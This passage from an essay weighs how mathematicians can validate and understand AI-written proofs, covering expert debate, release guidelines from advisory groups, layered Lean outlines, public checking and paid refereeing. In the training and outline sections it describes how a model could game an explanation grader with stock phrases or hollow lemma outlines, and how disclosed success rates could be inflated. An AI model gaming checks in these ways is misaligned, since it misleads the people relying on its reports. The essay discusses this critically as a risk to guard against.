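Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that understanding has always been selective. Proofs and Prompts published his response alongside Doğan's. He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they do not fully understand, and that no individual can understand every part of the classification of finite simple groups. He concludes that building on machine-checked AI proofs gives mathematicians more tools. He adds that having too many such proofs might even be useful, because it would force people to decide what is worth understanding.

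This is a good reply to the view that each mathematician must understand everything they cite, but a weaker one to the worry about collective understanding. Someone who cites a theorem without having read the proof normally relies on someone else who has. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the question of how a community can know a result if nobody in it has read the proof. Nguyen compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets people find their position without expertise. But engineers understand how satellite navigation works, whereas nobody could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came out.

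A chain of unread proofs also relies heavily on the checking software. One false theorem implies every statement in Lean's logic, so a single mistake in a shared library could make everything built on it worthless. DeMillo and Lipton report that in the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-written disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that an independent checker also missed the error. Such a mistake is alarming but unusually easy to clean up, because once programmers fix the bug, they can run every old proof through the corrected kernel in days. If referees had shared a misconception for ten years, nobody could recheck their work that quickly.

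In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but decline because they value the understanding they would gain from running the experiments themselves. He argues that keeping AI away from a mathematical problem that matters to the public needs to be justified by public benefit, and that people may wonder why anyone funds work on a problem that doesn't matter.

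Juhász is replying to people who want to ban AI from mathematics or reserve certain problems for humans. His argument applies much less to requests for clear proofs, because he assumes that AI will provide them. He writes that when an AI system produces a "checkable, human-readable proof", others can study and generalize its techniques. An unreadable proof provides only part of that benefit.

DeMillo and Lipton don't want to ban machine-checked proofs either. So the dispute is mostly about how much an unread proof is worth and who should explain it, not about whether anyone may publish one.

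### What better explanations would settle

If an AI model could explain any of its proofs as well as the best human lecturer, Cohn's complaint that AI solutions are cryptic and badly motivated would no longer apply, and Juhász would have the readable proofs he assumes. The evidence on whether this will happen is mixed so far. In First Proof's October round, the most successful system explained some of its proofs very well and others badly. Juhász thinks that AI may soon become good at building theories as well as solving problems, and Doğan asks why anyone should assume that it will master proving and remain weak at everything else.

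Whether a perfect explanation would be enough is also an empirical question. Cohn thinks that nobody can understand anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher, and that people have to question the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. If he is right, better explanations will shorten the time a person needs to understand a proof, but only up to a point. Researchers could test this by giving mathematicians an AI-written explanation and asking them to adapt the argument to a new problem.

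Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and the medallists call it the primary goal. No experiment can show which view is right, but one can ask who is funding the research and what they want from it. A company that needs a secure code may want only the theorem, while a university that trains students needs people who can explain it.

How long a rule should last depends on its purpose. Companies that pay for human write-ups because models write badly can stop when models improve. A rule that authors must understand their own papers would still be needed then, though better models would make it easier to follow.

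### Training models to explain themselves

Only the companies that develop AI systems can change how those systems are trained. They could reward clear writing directly, or leave the solver unchanged and add a translator, which reduced accuracy only slightly on grade-school problems. Either change would mainly help people understand proofs. It would also help them check the steps of a proof that exists only in prose, but it wouldn't show whether a formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem.

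The difficulty is defining what to reward. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests a criterion for what he calls a motivated explanation. A new idea may appear only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof starts with definitions.

Macbeth's solution to the triangle problem shows the difference. It introduces *p* = *b* + *c* − *a*, *q* = *c* + *a* − *b* and *r* = *a* + *b* − *c* without explaining why. A motivated version would begin with the obstacle that we know only that any two of the sides *a*, *b* and *c* are together longer than the third, which gives three awkward inequalities. If we write the problem in terms of *p*, *q* and *r* instead, these inequalities become *p* > 0, *q* > 0 and *r* > 0, which are much easier to use.

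Sanderson doubts that such explanations will ever have an equivalent of Lean. But he thinks there is something close to a yes-or-no answer to whether it is clear where each new idea came from. A grading model could check this for every definition in a proof and reward the model that wrote the proof accordingly. No developer has reported training a model this way, and the closest experiments, such as DeepSeekMath-V2, rewarded rigour.

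A model could easily learn to satisfy the grader without explaining anything. It might put "To overcome this difficulty, we introduce" before every definition, whether or not it had described a difficulty. Developers would need to check the grader's judgments against people's from time to time. They could hide a definition, show graduate students the text before it, and ask what the missing object needs to do. If the students can't tell, the text hasn't motivated the definition.

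The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence offers a simpler proposal that requires no new training. The group consists of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to prompt a model to rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, before releasing it. The group accepts that the result may fall short of good human writing, but says this doesn't excuse a company from trying. An extra model run takes few resources compared with several experts each spending days on a bad draft.

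### Outlines linked to the formal proof

An AI system could also deliver its proof in layers, so that people can choose how much to read. At the top would be a short statement for everybody, below it an outline of named steps, and at the bottom the full formal proof. Suppose the theorem is that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6. The part for people might look like this:

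```
import Mathlib

/-- Main theorem. -/
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry

/-- Step 1: one of two neighbouring numbers is even. -/
theorem two_dvd (n : ℤ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := sorry

/-- Step 2: one of three neighbouring numbers is a multiple of 3. -/
theorem three_dvd (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `sorry` marks an omitted proof, which here is in another file. The first statement is enough for readers who only want to use the theorem. The two steps show why it is true, since a multiple of both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6. The kernel checks the hidden proofs, so this format can help with all three questions of validation.

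Layers matter more as proofs get longer. Suppose an AI system divides a formal proof of 76,000 lines, the length of Sernau's compact version of the Riemann hypothesis proof, into 3,800 named results of 20 lines each. If each result follows from at most ten others in the layer below, four layers can hold them all. A reader who wants to follow one part of the argument from the main theorem down to the details has to read about 40 statements instead of 3,800. Understanding the whole proof would still take far longer, and every unfamiliar definition adds to the work.

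People have used formats like this for years. In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended writing ordinary proofs as numbered steps, with the proof of each step nested beneath it. Teams that formalize large theorems often write a "blueprint", a prose outline whose lemmas link to their Lean versions. The illustrated map of the AI-written Riemann hypothesis proof did much the same, but somebody had to draw it up after the release. AGMAI asks companies to provide such links in machine-readable form, along with a file of trusted statements for comparator to check against. The AI system that wrote the proof could presumably produce both easily, but people would still have to read the statements.

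A company could comply with this format without explaining anything. Its outline might consist of one "key lemma" that merely restates the theorem, for example that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) always equals 6 times some whole number. All of the difficulty would then be in the lemma's hidden proof. A limit on the length of each step would prevent that, but a system could get around the limit by cutting the proof at arbitrary points into thousands of lemmas called `step_0001`, `step_0002` and so on, none of which means anything by itself. Lean can list the steps the final proof depends on, which would expose an outline attached to an unrelated proof, but a reader would still have to judge whether the steps are natural.

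### What companies and authors should disclose

Some proposals concern what should accompany a proof, not the proof itself. The earliest is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which 16 researchers wrote after a conference in Leiden and published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, reports that more than 2,100 mathematicians signed it within nine days. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to take full responsibility for their papers, but it doesn't ask for a ban on AI. It also suggests that societies and journals might require a human description of an AI proof's central arguments, and formal verification when appropriate.

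A human description of the main ideas would help most with understanding, and formal verification would help most with correctness. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may slow research, and they ask mathematicians to consider whether preserving these values may be "worth a delay in obtaining results", for example when choosing a less powerful tool whose developer respects those values.

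AI companies can ignore the proposal, since its signatories have no authority over them. An author could also appear to comply by having a model write the "human" description and then signing for a proof they have not read. The Harvard report tries to rule this out by saying that, unless a paper lists who did what, its authors should together understand it in detail, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces that responsibility.

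Gowers attended the conference but didn't sign the Leiden Declaration either. siliconreckoner says in *mathematics is not rational really* that Gowers objects to the clause reserving credit and responsibility for humans. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman says the recommendations do more to protect the culture of mathematics than its values. That seems fair for the rules on credit but less so for those on responsibility, because readers of a difficult proof benefit from having somebody who can answer questions about it, whatever they think about AI authorship.

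AGMAI addresses its requests directly to companies. It formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about creating an external advisory board, and they decided to create an independent group instead. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians how the company should release such results, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September.

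AGMAI's recommendations for a result depend on whether a person fully understands the proof. If somebody does, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as mathematicians already do. If nobody does, the company may still release the result, but should help pay for the work of understanding the proof. It should also publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

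OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later, so the requests got an early test:

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Released hundreds of results from an internal model |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
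| Publish the time and cost for each result | Published the average amount of computation |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 300 main results out of 719 |

In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice, that companies shouldn't test such problems on internal models at all. OpenAI had announced over 100 solutions eight days before AGMAI published its request, so it had clearly done much of this testing by then. But it released the results without the requested prompts, which would have been easy to include.

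Stopping all such testing would slow research more than anything else AGMAI asks for, because nobody would get these results until the company released the model. Publishing the prompts and costs would barely slow research, as the company already has them, but this information doesn't directly settle any of the three questions of validation. Prompts show how much a person guided the model. The number of failures helps readers judge how many errors to expect. Tao adds that because companies keep their failures to themselves, mathematicians can't tell which problems are still hard for AI.

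These disclosures are easy to manipulate. OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. If it had classed only 1,000 of those problems as of "comparable difficulty", it could have reported 37% for the same work. A summary of the model's reasoning could also leave out most of what the model tried. AGMAI also asks companies to explain how they chose the problems, which would make a misleading count easier to spot.

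### Public checking and paid refereeing

People still have to read the proofs, and the remaining proposals are ways to find readers. Trombetti wants ProofForum to work like GitHub, the site where programmers share and correct code. Anyone could post an AI-written proof, and others could point out gaps, repair them, find earlier sources, simplify the argument or certify that it seems right. The site would record each contribution separately. If an AI system writes 50 pages and a mathematician turns them into five clear ones, Trombetti thinks the mathematician should get credit for real intellectual work.

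Such a site could help with correctness and understanding, and it costs little to run. It could also save computation, since researchers could look up what AI systems have already tried before asking one to work on the same problem. Trombetti has posted several AI-written papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail, which he says is partly the point of the experiment.

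He doesn't yet report any results, and it isn't obvious who would volunteer. Cohn observes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, even if the polishers understand it better, so ProofForum depends on the change in hiring that the Harvard report recommends. A proof could also collect 20 approvals from people who skimmed it or asked a chatbot. Readers would learn more from comments that name the lemma somebody checked.

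Companies could pay for referees instead. Refereeing one result would cost $8,000, using the earlier estimate of 80 hours of reading per result and assuming a rate of $100 an hour. That is 8 to 80 times what Leech and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent on the computation for an average result. Refereeing all 372 would cost about $3 million, which a company that spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes proof could surely afford. The supply of experts is still the harder limit, since refereeing takes time away from their own research.

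First Proof has shown that paid-for AI runs and assembled panels can produce detailed referee reports within days, at least for short proofs of results that somebody already knew. But a company that hires its own referees has an interest in the outcome, and could end up buying the label "expert-refereed". DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that experts are now prescreening selected manuscripts. They object that it violates the ethics of peer review for a company to handpick referees who know where a paper came from and what verdict the company expects.

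AGMAI makes a broader request, that companies fund human understanding, and proposes a way around this problem for that funding. The companies would provide the money, and existing nonprofit institutions would decide how to spend it. If those institutions also chose the referees, they could hide the origin of each proof, as First Proof did, and include some proofs with known errors.

In their own proposal, DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one interesting theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send somebody who can explain the proof, defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience. This needs no website or budget, and the society accepts almost any reasonable abstract. Such a talk can't establish that every step is right, and AGMAI already advises giving talks on proofs that a person understands. But a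 talk would be harder to fake than any of the written requirements, because a speaker who has only memorized a model's summary will probably get stuck at the second or third question. Arranging one is also slow, since the company must first find or train a person who understands the proof.
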